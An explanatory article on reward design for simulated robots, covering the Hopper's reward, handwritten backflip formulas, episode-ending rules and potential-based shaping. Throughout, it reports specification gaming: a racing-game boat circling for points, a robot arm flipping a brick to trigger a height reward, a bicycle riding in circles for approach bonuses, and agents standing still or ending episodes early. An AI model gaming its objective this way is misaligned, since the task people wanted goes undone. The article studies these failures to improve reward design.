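# Reward design for simulated robots: why fixed objectives produce unintended behaviour

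## What a reward function tells a simulated robot

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a formula scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to raise its scores. Roboticists use it to get machines to walk, hop, grasp and fly, and they do most of the training in simulation, where a fall breaks nothing. Writing the scoring formula, or obtaining it some other way, is called reward design. This is difficult because a simple formula often captures the desired behaviour only roughly, and training may then produce behaviour that scores well but that nobody asked for. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) say this difficulty underlies wider concerns about AI systems whose objectives diverge from human values.

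### A robot with one leg

The Hopper is a simple simulated robot in a widely used collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the collection, describes the robot in its documentation, *Hopper*, as a two-dimensional figure with four body parts: a torso at the top, a thigh, a leg and a single foot. Three motorised hinges join these parts. The robot can travel forwards or backwards, rise, drop and tip over, but it cannot fall sideways because it moves in only two dimensions. The goal is for it to hop forwards.

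A robot's state is where its parts are and how fast they are moving at a given moment. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses the robot's next action from observations of that state. The Hopper's policy receives eleven numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the three joints, and six velocities. By default, these exclude the distance travelled, which encourages a gait that does not depend on the robot's position along the track. Each action consists of three numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torque, or turning force, at the three joints. The policy chooses a new action 125 times a second.

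A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions over a stretch of behaviour. An episode is one complete attempt. For the Hopper, an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds, and ends early if the torso sinks below 0.7 metres or tilts more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) in either direction.

At every step the reward function returns a number. With the default settings, the Hopper's is

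reward = 1 + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques)

The 1 is a reward for staying "healthy", Farama's word for keeping within the limits on height and tilt. Speed, in metres per second, and squared torque are features, which are measured quantities in the formula. The designer gives each feature a weight, here 1 and 0.001. Because no torque setting can exceed 1, the penalty is at most 0.003 a step, so it does little more than favour the lower-torque movement when two would otherwise score the same. A Hopper that stands still for the whole episode collects 1,000, while one that travels at two metres per second without falling collects about 3,000.

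The learning algorithm does not try to maximise the reward of any single step. It tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from the present moment onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, gives the standard definition:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Only the next reward counts when γ is 0, while distant rewards count almost in full when γ is close to 1.

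The discount factor looks like a technical setting, but it can change which behaviour comes out best. Suppose a Hopper could throw itself forwards and collect 4 a step for 50 steps before it fell. Added up without discounting, the lunge is worth 200 and standing still is worth 1,000. With γ at 0.99, the lunge is worth about 158 and standing still only about 100, so the order is reversed. (Steady hopping at 3 a step beats both on either count.)

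The rule that ends an episode also carries information about the task. Christiano and colleagues noticed this when they wanted a robot to learn from human judgments alone, so they replaced such rules with a penalty that the policy had to learn about. The default rule also prevents some tasks. If a Hopper attempted a backflip, the rule would end the episode about 11 degrees into the rotation.

### Training in a simulator

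A physics simulator is software that computes how bodies move and collide, in small steps of time. The Hopper runs on MuJoCo ("Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact"), which Google DeepMind acquired in 2021 and made open source in 2022, according to the company's *Overview*. *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes three calculations in each step. An actuator function converts the policy's action into torques, a dynamics function computes the accelerations produced by those torques and the other forces on the body, and an integrator updates the velocities and positions. For the Hopper, each step covers 0.002 seconds, and the simulator runs four steps per action. The result is an approximation. For instance, MuJoCo allows contacts to be soft, so a simulated foot may sink slightly into the floor.

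Roboticists accept the approximation because learning on a real machine is slow, expensive and dangerous. A two-legged robot typically needs tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable gait (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025, *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*). On hardware, that would mean months of continuous running, worn parts, bad falls and someone standing by to pick the robot up. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which presents a simulation framework built on NVIDIA's software, also notes that high-speed collisions and malfunctions can endanger people.

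In simulation the same practice takes very little time, since a graphics processor can run thousands of copies of the robot at once. In *MuJoCo Playground*, Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) trained 8,192 copies of a robot hand in parallel to turn a cube. The training took about 35 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. By October 2026, *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) described training complex control policies in minutes on consumer hardware. A simulator also gives the designer exact values for height, speed or contact to use in a reward function, which a real robot would have to estimate from its sensors. However, a policy that works in simulation may fail on the real machine, a problem roboticists call the sim-to-real gap.

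Zakka and colleagues want training to be fast partly because reward design takes trial and error. How a robot should behave is a matter of human preference, and designers rarely capture that preference in a formula at the first attempt. They have to train a policy, look at what it does and try again, which is much slower when a run takes ten hours instead of ten minutes.

### The task, the formula and the behaviour

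People loosely use the word "objective" for three different things. The first is the intended task, which is what the designer wants done, whether or not any formula states it. For the Hopper, this is to hop forwards. The second is the reward as written, which is the formula given above. It rewards the robot for keeping its torso up and moving to the right, but has no term for leaving the ground or landing. The third is the behaviour that training finds, which the designer discovers by watching the trained robot. With the Hopper, all three can agree well enough because hopping is a good way to move a one-legged body. This agreement comes from the robot's shape, and the formula alone does not guarantee it.

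A reward that stands in for the intended task in this way is a proxy reward. Sometimes the formula also differs from what its author meant to write. Earlier versions of the Hopper environment gave the "healthy" reward on every step, even when the robot was not healthy, and Farama lists the correction as a bug fix.

Unwanted behaviour can come from the training or from the reward formula. Suppose training ends with a Hopper that stands still for eight seconds and collects a reward of 1,000. The formula scores hopping well above standing, so the algorithm has failed to find the better behaviour, and longer or better training may fix this. Now suppose the policy reaches a very high score with a movement the designer would reject on sight. The fault is then in the formula, and more training will not fix it, because the training has already succeeded by the formula's measure.

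This is specification gaming, also called reward hacking: behaviour that satisfies the objective as written without achieving the intended task. The definition follows *Specification gaming* by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), who had collected around 60 examples. They attribute the behaviour to the task specification, which includes the training environment as well as the reward, and not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They note that a researcher who only wants to know how well an algorithm maximises a score has no reason to mind such behaviour, and may even take it as a good sign. It becomes a failure when someone wants the task done. The process requires no cunning, despite the word "gaming". The intended task is not part of the calculation, so the algorithm cannot prefer a solution that achieves it.

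The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The intended task was to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress around it, but the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough. The trained policy steered the boat into a lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

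### Fixed rewards and the alternatives

The CoastRunners score was a fixed reward, meaning a reward function that is set before training and doesn't change while the policy learns. The number it returns varies from moment to moment, but the rule that produces the number stays the same. If a designer stops training, rewrites the function and starts again, the reward is still fixed within each run. A fixed reward can't be corrected during a run, so the boat's thousandth lap of the lagoon scored as much as its first. Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of human feedback during training might have been enough to prevent the circling.

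Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, change the reward during training. They compute it with a neural network trained on human judgments, and they keep updating that network with new judgments while the policy is still learning. This makes the policy harder to train, so they had to favour learning algorithms that tolerate a changing reward.

Broadly, a designer can write the objective, demonstrate the behaviour or judge attempts at it. Writing the objective requires a formula based on quantities available from the robot's sensors or the simulator. This is easy for forward speed, but Christiano and colleagues give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks for which the formula is unclear.

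Designers can use demonstrations instead of writing a reward formula, at least at first. A person performs the task, and an algorithm either copies the behaviour or uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function that would explain it. Demonstrations can be hard to give for robots with many joints and bodies unlike a human's. An inferred reward can be as fixed as a handwritten one if the designer sets it before training and doesn't change it.

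To judge attempts, a person needs only to recognise good behaviour. But reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could practically score. Christiano and colleagues therefore collect human judgments on a small sample of behaviour and use them to train a reward model, a network that predicts how good a piece of behaviour is, to score the rest. The reward model is itself a proxy, and Krakovna and colleagues warn that a policy can exploit its errors too.

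OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained the simulated Hopper robot to do a backflip in two ways, first with a reward formula they had written by hand and separately from a person's comparisons of short video clips.

Making Stanford's radio-controlled helicopter perform a flip was difficult because the designer had to describe a path through the air that both counted as a flip and obeyed the helicopter's dynamics (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010, *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*). The group turned to an expert pilot for demonstrations. It had already used a pilot's flights to produce both a dynamics model and a reward function (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006, *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*).

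## Writing a reward by hand for a backflip

To write a reward by hand, a designer starts with quantities that the simulator can measure, such as speed, height or the angle of a joint. The designer gives each one a sign, which makes it a reward or a penalty, and a weight, which sets how much it counts relative to the others. Most designers also add a penalty for effort, since a simulated motor does not wear out and a policy may otherwise thrash its joints for a tiny gain in speed. They also have to decide when an attempt ends. The Hopper's standard reward involves all of these choices in a single line, so this section uses it to show how each can go wrong before turning to the backflip.

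### The standard Hopper reward, term by term

The forward term is the distance the torso has moved since the last action, divided by the 0.008 seconds between actions. A hop, a slide along the floor and a dive therefore all score the same if they move the torso the same distance in the same time. Only the rule that ends the episode makes the dive a poor long-term plan.

The bonus for staying up is even easier to collect, because the robot only has to stand still. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) describes a method that makes small random changes to a policy and moves towards the changes that score better. On the Hopper and three other simulated robots with a survival bonus, the method found policies that stood still for a thousand steps. One of these robots, the Humanoid, gets a bonus of 5 per step, so it scores almost 5,000 by standing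 still. Earlier researchers had treated scores of 2,500 and 5,280 on the Humanoid as marks of success, so a motionless robot would have passed the first and come close to the second.

The Hopper would have scored far higher by hopping, but a robot usually has to fall many times before it learns to hop, and every early fall loses the rest of the bonus. The paper suggests that the bonus was probably there to help policies that choose their actions partly at random, since these jitter constantly and cannot stand still. Its own policies did not jitter in this way, so it subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for scoring. The best version of the method then reached 3,120 on the Hopper in about 2,000 episodes. The right size for a bonus therefore depends partly on the learning algorithm, not only on the task. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) compared survival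 bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 and found that when the bonus is too large, a policy exploits it and neglects the other terms.

The effort penalty favours a robot that does nothing, though at a weight of 0.001 this hardly matters. At a weight of 1, full torque on all three joints would subtract 3 from the reward at each step, cancelling the whole reward for hopping at two metres per second. Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalties from their versions of these tasks because a person watching a video cannot see torque, so the penalty did not reflect viewers' preferences.

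### OpenAI's formula

None of these terms is much use for a backflip. OpenAI published the reward its researchers wrote instead, as a few lines of Python that amount to this:

reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × vel_act + 0.05 × backslide)

The code takes these four quantities from the policy's action and the eleven observations, which it identifies only by their position in the list, counting from 0. Readers therefore need to know the order of the list to understand what the formula rewards. *Mujoco* (2020), a programmer's guide, reproduces the source code from Gym, the original name of the collection that contains the Hopper. Gym's code limits each velocity to the range from −10 to 10, then lists the height and angles, followed by the six velocities. The Farama Foundation's current documentation gives the same order.

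| Quantity | How the code computes it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| backroll | minus observation 7 | how fast the torso is turning backwards, in radians per second |
| height | observation 0 | height of the torso, in metres |
| vel_act | each of the three torques times the matching joint speed (observations 8, 9 and 10), added up | how hard the motors are driving the joints in the direction they are already moving |
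| backslide | minus observation 5 | how fast the torso is travelling backwards, in metres per second |

In the robot's model file, a positive rotation tips the top of the torso forwards, so the minus sign in backroll makes a backward roll count as positive.

The third quantity, vel_act, measures mechanical power. It is positive when the motors push the joints along and negative when they slow them down. The standard Hopper reward penalizes effort, but this formula rewards it, presumably because a flip needs a hard push off the ground.

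Suppose the torso is turning backwards at 5 radians per second (about 290 degrees per second) at a height of 1.2 metres, with a vel_act of 2 and a backward speed of 1 metre per second. The bracket comes to 1 + 0.36 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 1.61, and multiplying by 5 gives a reward of 8.05 for that step. If the robot had the same height and vel_act but was not turning, the reward would be zero.

Multiplying the terms instead of adding them makes height and effort count only while the robot is rolling. In a sum, the height term alone would give the robot 0.36 a step just for standing, much as the survival bonus does. Even while the robot is rolling, height and effort have a fairly small effect on the reward. In the example, one more radian per second of rotation would add 1.61, while another ten centimetres of height would add 0.15.

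A full turn is 2π radians and the policy acts 125 times a second, so the values of backroll over one backward turn add up to about 785, however long the turn takes. This holds up to 10 radians per second, where Gym caps the reading. If the torso stays near its starting height of 1.25 metres and the other two quantities average zero, the turn earns about 1,080 points before discounting. The total reward is therefore roughly proportional to the number of backward turns, and a policy scores higher by fitting more of them into the episode.

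### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no term for landing on the foot, ending upright, or moving smoothly. The Hopper's observations do not include whether the foot is touching the ground, so a formula built from them could reward a landing only indirectly.

In principle, the robot could earn much of the reward without leaving the floor. If it rolled backwards along the ground at 5 radians per second with its torso at a height of 0.2 metres, the bracket would be 1.06 and the reward 5.3 per step, about two-thirds of the 8.05 in the example above. The Hopper's long, thin body may not be able to keep rolling like this.

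A clean landing does have some indirect value, because a Hopper that lands on its foot can jump straight into the next flip, while one that lands flat on its back stops turning and earns nothing until it starts turning again. This may be why the formula worked as well as it did. But the formula also slightly discourages the robot from cushioning its fall, because a soft landing requires the motors to resist the joints as they fold, which makes vel_act negative. If the robot touches down at 1.2 metres, still turning backwards at 5 radians per second, a vel_act of −5 reduces the reward for that step from 6.8 to 4.3.

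The product can also reward a roll in the wrong direction, since two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. With a height of 1.2, a vel_act of −20 and a backslide of 0, the bracket is 1 + 0.36 − 2 = −0.64. If the robot is rolling forwards at 5 radians per second, backroll is −5 and the reward is +3.2.

The motors can produce this, at least briefly. Each torque lies between −1 and 1 and each recorded joint speed between −10 and 10, so vel_act can range from −30 to 30. With these values of height and backslide, the bracket is negative when vel_act is below −13.6. Two joints moving at full recorded speed against full opposing torque would be enough to make it negative.

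The robot could not keep this up for long, however. According to the model file, the thigh and leg joints can each turn through 150 degrees, which takes about a quarter of a second at 10 radians per second, and the foot joint has a smaller range. Braking also slows the joints. To keep braking, the robot would need to get them moving again, either by falling or by using its motors. Whenever the motors drive the joints, vel_act is positive and a forward roll loses points again. This is all arithmetic, not observed behaviour. A designer who noticed the problem could stop the bracket from going below zero, and the forward roll would then earn nothing.

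OpenAI's handwritten reward did produce a robot that flipped backwards. Writing the formula took two hours. The post says the result "succeeds" but is "a lot less elegant" than the flip trained from a person's comparisons of video clips, which took less than an hour of that person's time. In their paper on the comparison method, Christiano and colleagues had called it unclear how to write a reward by hand for behaviours like this one. The published formula shows that a few lines are enough to produce a backflip, though not a good one. This is thin evidence about handwritten rewards in general, because it covers one task and the people judging the elegance had built the rival method, but readers can compare the two animations themselves.

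### How the end of an episode changes the reward

The backflip formula works only if the designer also turns off the Hopper's default rule for ending an attempt. Later versions of Gym have a setting for this. With the rule on, an attempt would end after the robot had earned about 34 points.

The rules for ending an episode affect what a policy learns, because the robot receives no reward after the episode ends. Ending early lowers the total reward if the remaining rewards would have been positive, and raises it if they would have been negative. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from people, includes a simple example. An agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. The best policy is to keep alternating if every step earns +1, and to end the episode at once if every step earns −1.

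The same reversal is easy to produce in the Hopper. Suppose a designer tries to make it move faster by replacing the bonus of 1 with a penalty of 2 per step. A Hopper moving forwards at 1.5 metres per second now loses 0.5 on every step, or 500 over a full episode, while one that dives to the floor within 20 steps loses at most 40. As long as the robot is slower than 2 metres per second, it does better by ending the episode.

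*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) measured this effect in a method that rewards a policy for behaviour that a second network cannot distinguish from demonstrations. When the rewards were always positive, the agents ran every episode to the time limit and failed to learn the task in any environment. Always-negative rewards worked better in environments where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where episodes could also end in other ways, agents with always-negative rewards ended them sooner than agents whose rewards could be positive or negative, but succeeded less often.

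An ending rule carries information about the task. A Hopper that stops collecting positive rewards whenever its torso tips over will learn to keep its torso up, even if nobody has said that it should. This would have contaminated Christiano and colleagues' experiment, so they replaced the robots' ending rules with a penalty and let every episode run for its full length. In the Atari games they also used, they stopped telling the learning algorithm when the player had lost a life.

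Learning a reward from comparisons also requires care because a preference between two clips of equal length shows only which should have the higher total reward. Adding 10 to the reward for every step would leave the preference unchanged. The extra 10 doesn't affect which policy is best when episodes have a fixed length, but if an episode can end early, it may determine whether the robot tries to survive or to finish quickly. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) deals with this by choosing the reward's sign in advance. In its landing task, the end of an episode generally means success, so it allows only negative rewards, which give the policy a reason to land rather than linger.

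Another option is to add an explicit penalty for ending the episode, which the designer can at least see and adjust. The reward in *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has four positive terms and twelve penalties. One of these is a termination penalty with a weight of −10, tied to contact by the arms, body or head. For comparison, the term for matching the desired walking speed has a weight of 2.

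The designer also has to choose how episodes begin. Using the same reward formula throughout, in a different simulator, Bullet, Reda and colleagues trained one Hopper from almost the same pose every time. It scored about 2,300 from that pose, but about 400 when they started it with joint angles drawn from 40 percent of each joint's range. A Hopper trained on those varied starts scored about 1,000.

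### Rewards with many terms

Later handwritten backflip rewards include the landing and are much longer. In *Stage-Wise Reward Shaping for Acrobatic Robots*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) explain that a single set of weights suits a flip badly because the reward should emphasise jumping at the start and landing afterwards. They divide a four-legged robot's flip into five stages: stand, sit, jump, air and land. The robot earns reward for rotating backwards in the jump and air stages and is penalised for moving in the other three.

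Kim and colleagues also say that choosing a weight for every term is laborious. They avoid part of this work by taking the safety terms out of the sum and setting limits on them instead. For example, the robot's body may touch the ground on only about 2.5 percent of steps on average, even if touching it more often would earn more reward. The policy they trained this way performed the backflip on a real robot.

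In *Learning Motion Skills with Adaptive Assistive Curriculum Force in Humanoid Robots*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a similar division for the Unitree G1, a 35-kilogram humanoid. Their backflip reward has fourteen terms, one of which concerns a helping force that the simulator applies to the robot early in training and later withdraws. Backward rotation has a weight of 0.5 during the jump and 2 in the air, while sudden changes in action have a weight of −0.01. The largest weight by far, 20, is for staying still after landing.

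The balance between turning and landing is very different from that in OpenAI's formula. The G1's policy acts 50 times a second, so a full turn made entirely in the air would earn about 630 points from the rotation term. After touching down, a perfectly still robot earns 20 points a step, which adds up to the same total in little more than 0.6 seconds. The landing term is also strict, since a robot drifting at only 0.1 metres per second gets 7.4 points a step instead of 20. With the helping force, the method succeeded more than 90 percent of the time in simulation. Cao and colleagues lacked the money and space to try the flip on a real G1.

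Dividing the movement into stages means the rules for switching between them can also be wrong. Height and foot contact mostly determine when the G1 moves from one stage to the next. If an ordinary jump meets those conditions, the robot could reach the landing stage and collect the large reward without turning over. The switching rules therefore help define the task, as do the rules for ending an episode.

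Walking rewards have grown in the same way. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on agile humanoid walking, sorts its reward terms into four groups. Task terms reward the robot for following a commanded speed and have relatively large weights. Locomotion terms concern when each foot should be on the ground, and gait-shaping terms concern posture and the path of the limbs. Regularisation terms are usually small penalties for jerky or wasteful movement.

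The humanoid walking reward in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from November 2026, has seventeen terms, not counting a separate safety reward. These are nine of them:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Forward speed close to a target | 1, rising to 3 |
| Keeping to a straight line | 1.5, rising to 3 |
| Symmetry between the legs | 3 |
| Upright body | 1.8 |
| Body at a set height | 1 |
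| Error in how high the feet lift | −2 |
| Change in action from one step to the next | −0.15 |
| Staying up | 0.05 |
| Force of the feet on landing | −0.001 |

The weights alone do not show which terms matter most, because the quantities are in different units. A landing force of 1,000 newtons subtracts a full point, even though the landing-force term has the smallest weight in the table. Unlike the Hopper's speed term, this one is greatest when the robot matches a target speed, so the robot gains nothing by going faster than that.

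The bonus for staying up is 0.05, down from 1 in the Hopper, but a robot can still earn reward by standing still. If each positive term reaches its full weight when the error is zero, as is usual for functions of this kind, a robot standing motionless, upright, at the right height and facing straight ahead collects 1.8 + 1 + 0.05 from three of the terms. It also gets between 1.5 and 3 for keeping to a straight line, even though it isn't walking, for a total of at least 4.35 points per step. Walking well scores higher, as hopping does for the Hopper, but the robot still has to learn to do it during training.

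## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the task

Long reward functions for walking are usually dense, meaning that they give a robot feedback at every step. A sparse reward stays constant, usually at zero, until something decisive happens, such as the robot reaching a goal or falling over. Sparse rewards are harder to get wrong, because the designer only has to recognise success or failure. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), points out that a person can set such a task without knowing how to solve it. However, learning from a sparse reward may be very slow, or may never start.

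### Too few successes to learn from

A learning algorithm can improve a policy only if some attempts score higher than others. If every attempt scores zero, the policy stays more or less random.

Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulated bicycle that learned to balance with only a sparse reward: 0 at each step and −1 when it fell. The discount factor was 0.99, and the policy chose among nine combinations of turning the handlebars and leaning. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was seven metres. On average the bicycle fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds. The sparse reward worked because an untrained rider falls in every attempt, and discounting reduces the penalty for later falls. Measured from the start of an attempt, a fall after 10 steps is worth about −0.9 and a fall after 100 steps about −0.37, so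 even the earliest attempts gave the algorithm something to improve on.

A robot may never succeed at a longer task by chance. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated robot arm and gripper, with nine joints in total, 7.5 seconds to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. With a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise, the arm never learned the task. It could learn to grasp a brick, or to stack one already in its gripper, when trained on each skill separately.

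They then tried shaping, which means adding intermediate rewards to guide learning towards a goal that the robot rarely reaches by chance. They trained ten policies with each version of the reward:

| Reward | What the arm learned |
|---|---|
| 1 for stacked bricks | Nothing useful |
| Also 0.25 when the first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | To grasp, very slowly |
| Also 0.125 when the fingers are around the first brick | To grasp much sooner, but not to stack |
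| Also terms that rise smoothly as the fingers near the first brick, and as the held brick nears the second | The whole task |

The last version needed fewer than 10 million steps of experience, or about 67,000 attempts. However, shaping does not always make a sparse reward work. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) found that a sparse reward failed on most of its tasks for a simulated hand. With shaping, one learning algorithm began to learn, but a second still learned poorly.

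### Bonuses that replaced the task

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, also wanted the bicycle to ride to a distant goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that the reward function rewarded this behaviour. On each lap of a circle with a radius of 20 metres, the bicycle earns a reward for getting about 40 metres closer to a distant goal and is not punished for moving the same distance away again.

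Klassen reduces the problem to a few states in a row. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100, so the bicycle should go straight there. A step forwards and a step back give −2 in total. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal, the same two steps give 1. Without discounting, a bicycle that moves back and forth for long enough collects more reward than it could by reaching the goal.

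A soccer-playing robot failed in much the same way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) report in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that its designers added a reward for touching the ball, since a player needs the ball to score, and the robot learned to keep touching it. Course slides from Brown University (2024) attribute this to the rewards for touching the ball adding up until they outweigh the reward for scoring. For example, if a goal were worth 10 and a touch 0.1, a robot that touched the ball five times a second would earn the equivalent of a goal every 20 seconds.

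Choosing very unequal weights makes this less likely. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a goal has a weight of 1,000 and speed towards the ball has a weight of 0.05. A robot running straight at the ball at one metre per second would need 20,000 steps to earn as much as one goal. But the designer still has to find weights small enough to be safe and large enough to help.

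While Popov and colleagues were still adjusting their arm's rewards, it learned another kind of shortcut. The grasping reward was supposed to detect a lifted brick from its height, but they had measured the height at the wrong point on the brick, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as the bottom face. Flipping the brick over raised its bottom face, so the arm collected the reward without picking the brick up. Krakovna and colleagues add that a fuller description of a stacked brick would require its top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

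In another version, the arm did not stack the brick because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. With the values in the table, this would be a fault of learning, unlike the earlier failure. A stacked brick earns 1 per step and a held brick at most 0.5, so stacking is the better policy if there is time to do it. But the arm had to pass through a period of lower reward to stack the brick, and training had not produced a policy that did so.

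### Taking the bonus back

The bicycle could collect a bonus, undo the progress and collect the bonus again. Ng and colleagues' remedy is to subtract the bonus whenever the robot loses ground. The designer chooses a potential function, written Φ (phi), which assigns a number to every state. States that seem closer to success usually get higher numbers. For each move from a state s to a state s′, the robot receives an extra reward of

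F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor used in training. The theorem says that a policy is best under the original reward plus F exactly when it is best under the original reward alone. This holds for any Φ, even a badly chosen one.

The simplest way to see why, and the one that Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, use, is to add up the extra rewards along a trajectory. With discounting, the first three are:

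- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. So does γ²Φ(s₂). The sum telescopes, and after n steps only the two ends are left:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Φ(s₀) depends only on the starting state, so the policy cannot affect it. The other term, the discounted potential of the last state reached, approaches zero as the run gets longer if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the episode ends sooner, the term is zero as long as the designer has set the potential of every terminal state to zero. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and cannot change which policy is best.

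Suppose the bicycle starts 100 metres from the goal. With a bonus of 1 for each metre towards the goal and nothing for each metre away, riding 10 metres forwards and 10 metres back earns 10 points per lap, and a hundred laps earn 1,000. Now let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, and take γ = 1. Riding from 100 metres to 90 earns −90 − (−100) = 10, and riding back earns −100 − (−90) = −10. The lap earns 0, as does any other route that ends where it began.

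Without the condition on final states, a bicycle that covered 60 metres and then fell over would keep 60 points for the ride. If the potential is zero both after a fall and at the goal, the bicycle gets 40 more points when it falls. Its total is then 100, the same as for a bicycle that reaches the goal, so only the original reward separates the two outcomes.

With γ below 1, shaping can give points for standing still. At γ = 0.99, a bicycle standing still 100 metres from the goal receives 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 point per step. This gives it no advantage over riding, because the discounted sum of 1 point per step forever is 100, exactly what the bicycle would get from shaping if it rode to the goal.

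Ng and colleagues also proved that any change that isn't potential-based, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant, may make a worse policy earn the most reward unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that were not potential-based. Krakovna and colleagues explain the CoastRunners boat's behaviour the same way, treating the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward.

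Many simulated robots now have rewards close to this form. The navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* reward the robot for how much closer it has moved to the goal since the last step, and subtract the same amount if it moves away by that distance. *MyoChallenge 2025* (2026), a competition report on controlling simulated human bodies, describes a target-reaching reward that uses the same difference in distance and adds a bonus for arriving. Both leave out γ, so the gains and losses do not cancel exactly when training discounts later rewards. If the bicycle covers one metre per step and γ is 0.99, endless 10-metre laps earn about 5 points in total, compared with about 53 under the one-sided bonus.

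A designer can also stop the circling by giving each bonus only once. *Adaptive Policy Switching of Two-Wheeled Differential Robots for Traversing over Diverse Terrains* (2026) does this with a series of rings around the target. A robot that leaves a ring and comes back doesn't get that ring's bonus again. This limits how much the robot can collect, but a robot that gets close and then fails still keeps its bonuses, so the theorem doesn't apply.

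### What the theorem leaves unprotected

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies for the original reward unchanged, even if that reward doesn't describe the intended task. Shaping the CoastRunners score this way would leave circling in the lagoon as good a policy as before, and OpenAI's backflip formula would still have no term for landing. The theorem is most useful when the designer can define success simply and put all the hints into the potential. If the arm's only ordinary reward had been for stacked bricks, with the height of the bottom face as the potential, flipping the brick would have earned one bonus as it turned over, not a reward at every step afterwards.

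The theorem does not cover how long a policy takes to learn. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how shaping affects learning in small grid mazes, with ten training runs for each combination of maze, reward and field of view. In one maze, the agent had to find a single gap in a line of lava while seeing only a small area around itself. They compared a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal with one based on the length of the shortest safe path. With the wider field of view, policies trained on path length reached the goal 93 percent of the time by the end of training, compared with 76 percent for policies trained without shaping. Policies trained with the straight-line potential reached it 61 percent of the time, but the runs varied so much that their overall learning could not be distinguished from learning without shaping. In a second maze, with a wall instead of lava, the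 straight-line potential clearly slowed learning when the agent had the narrower view.

None of the 20 runs with the one-sided bonus learned either maze, although the bonus used the same distance information as the straight-line potential. The agents went round in loops, much as the bicycle had 28 years earlier.

The rule about final states had a side effect in the lava maze. Stepping into lava, which would be a crash for a real robot, ended the episode, so the agent received its remaining distance as a bonus when it died. This cannot make dying the best policy, because an agent that reaches the goal gets the same total from shaping plus the task reward. But an untrained policy has not yet found the goal. During the first 500,000 steps with the wider view, 53 percent of episodes with the straight-line potential ended in lava, compared with 23 percent without shaping.

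Even a sensible potential can fail for reasons that are hard to identify. In the maze with the wall and the narrower view, 3 of the 10 runs with the path-length potential never learned, while every run without shaping learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the small reward for standing still was the cause. They shifted the potential so that standing still was penalised, but 2 of 10 runs failed anyway. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on safe learning, reports similar problems in another grid world. Potential-based shaping made one algorithm less stable and left it with a suboptimal policy, and it led another to a policy that stayed safe but earned no reward.

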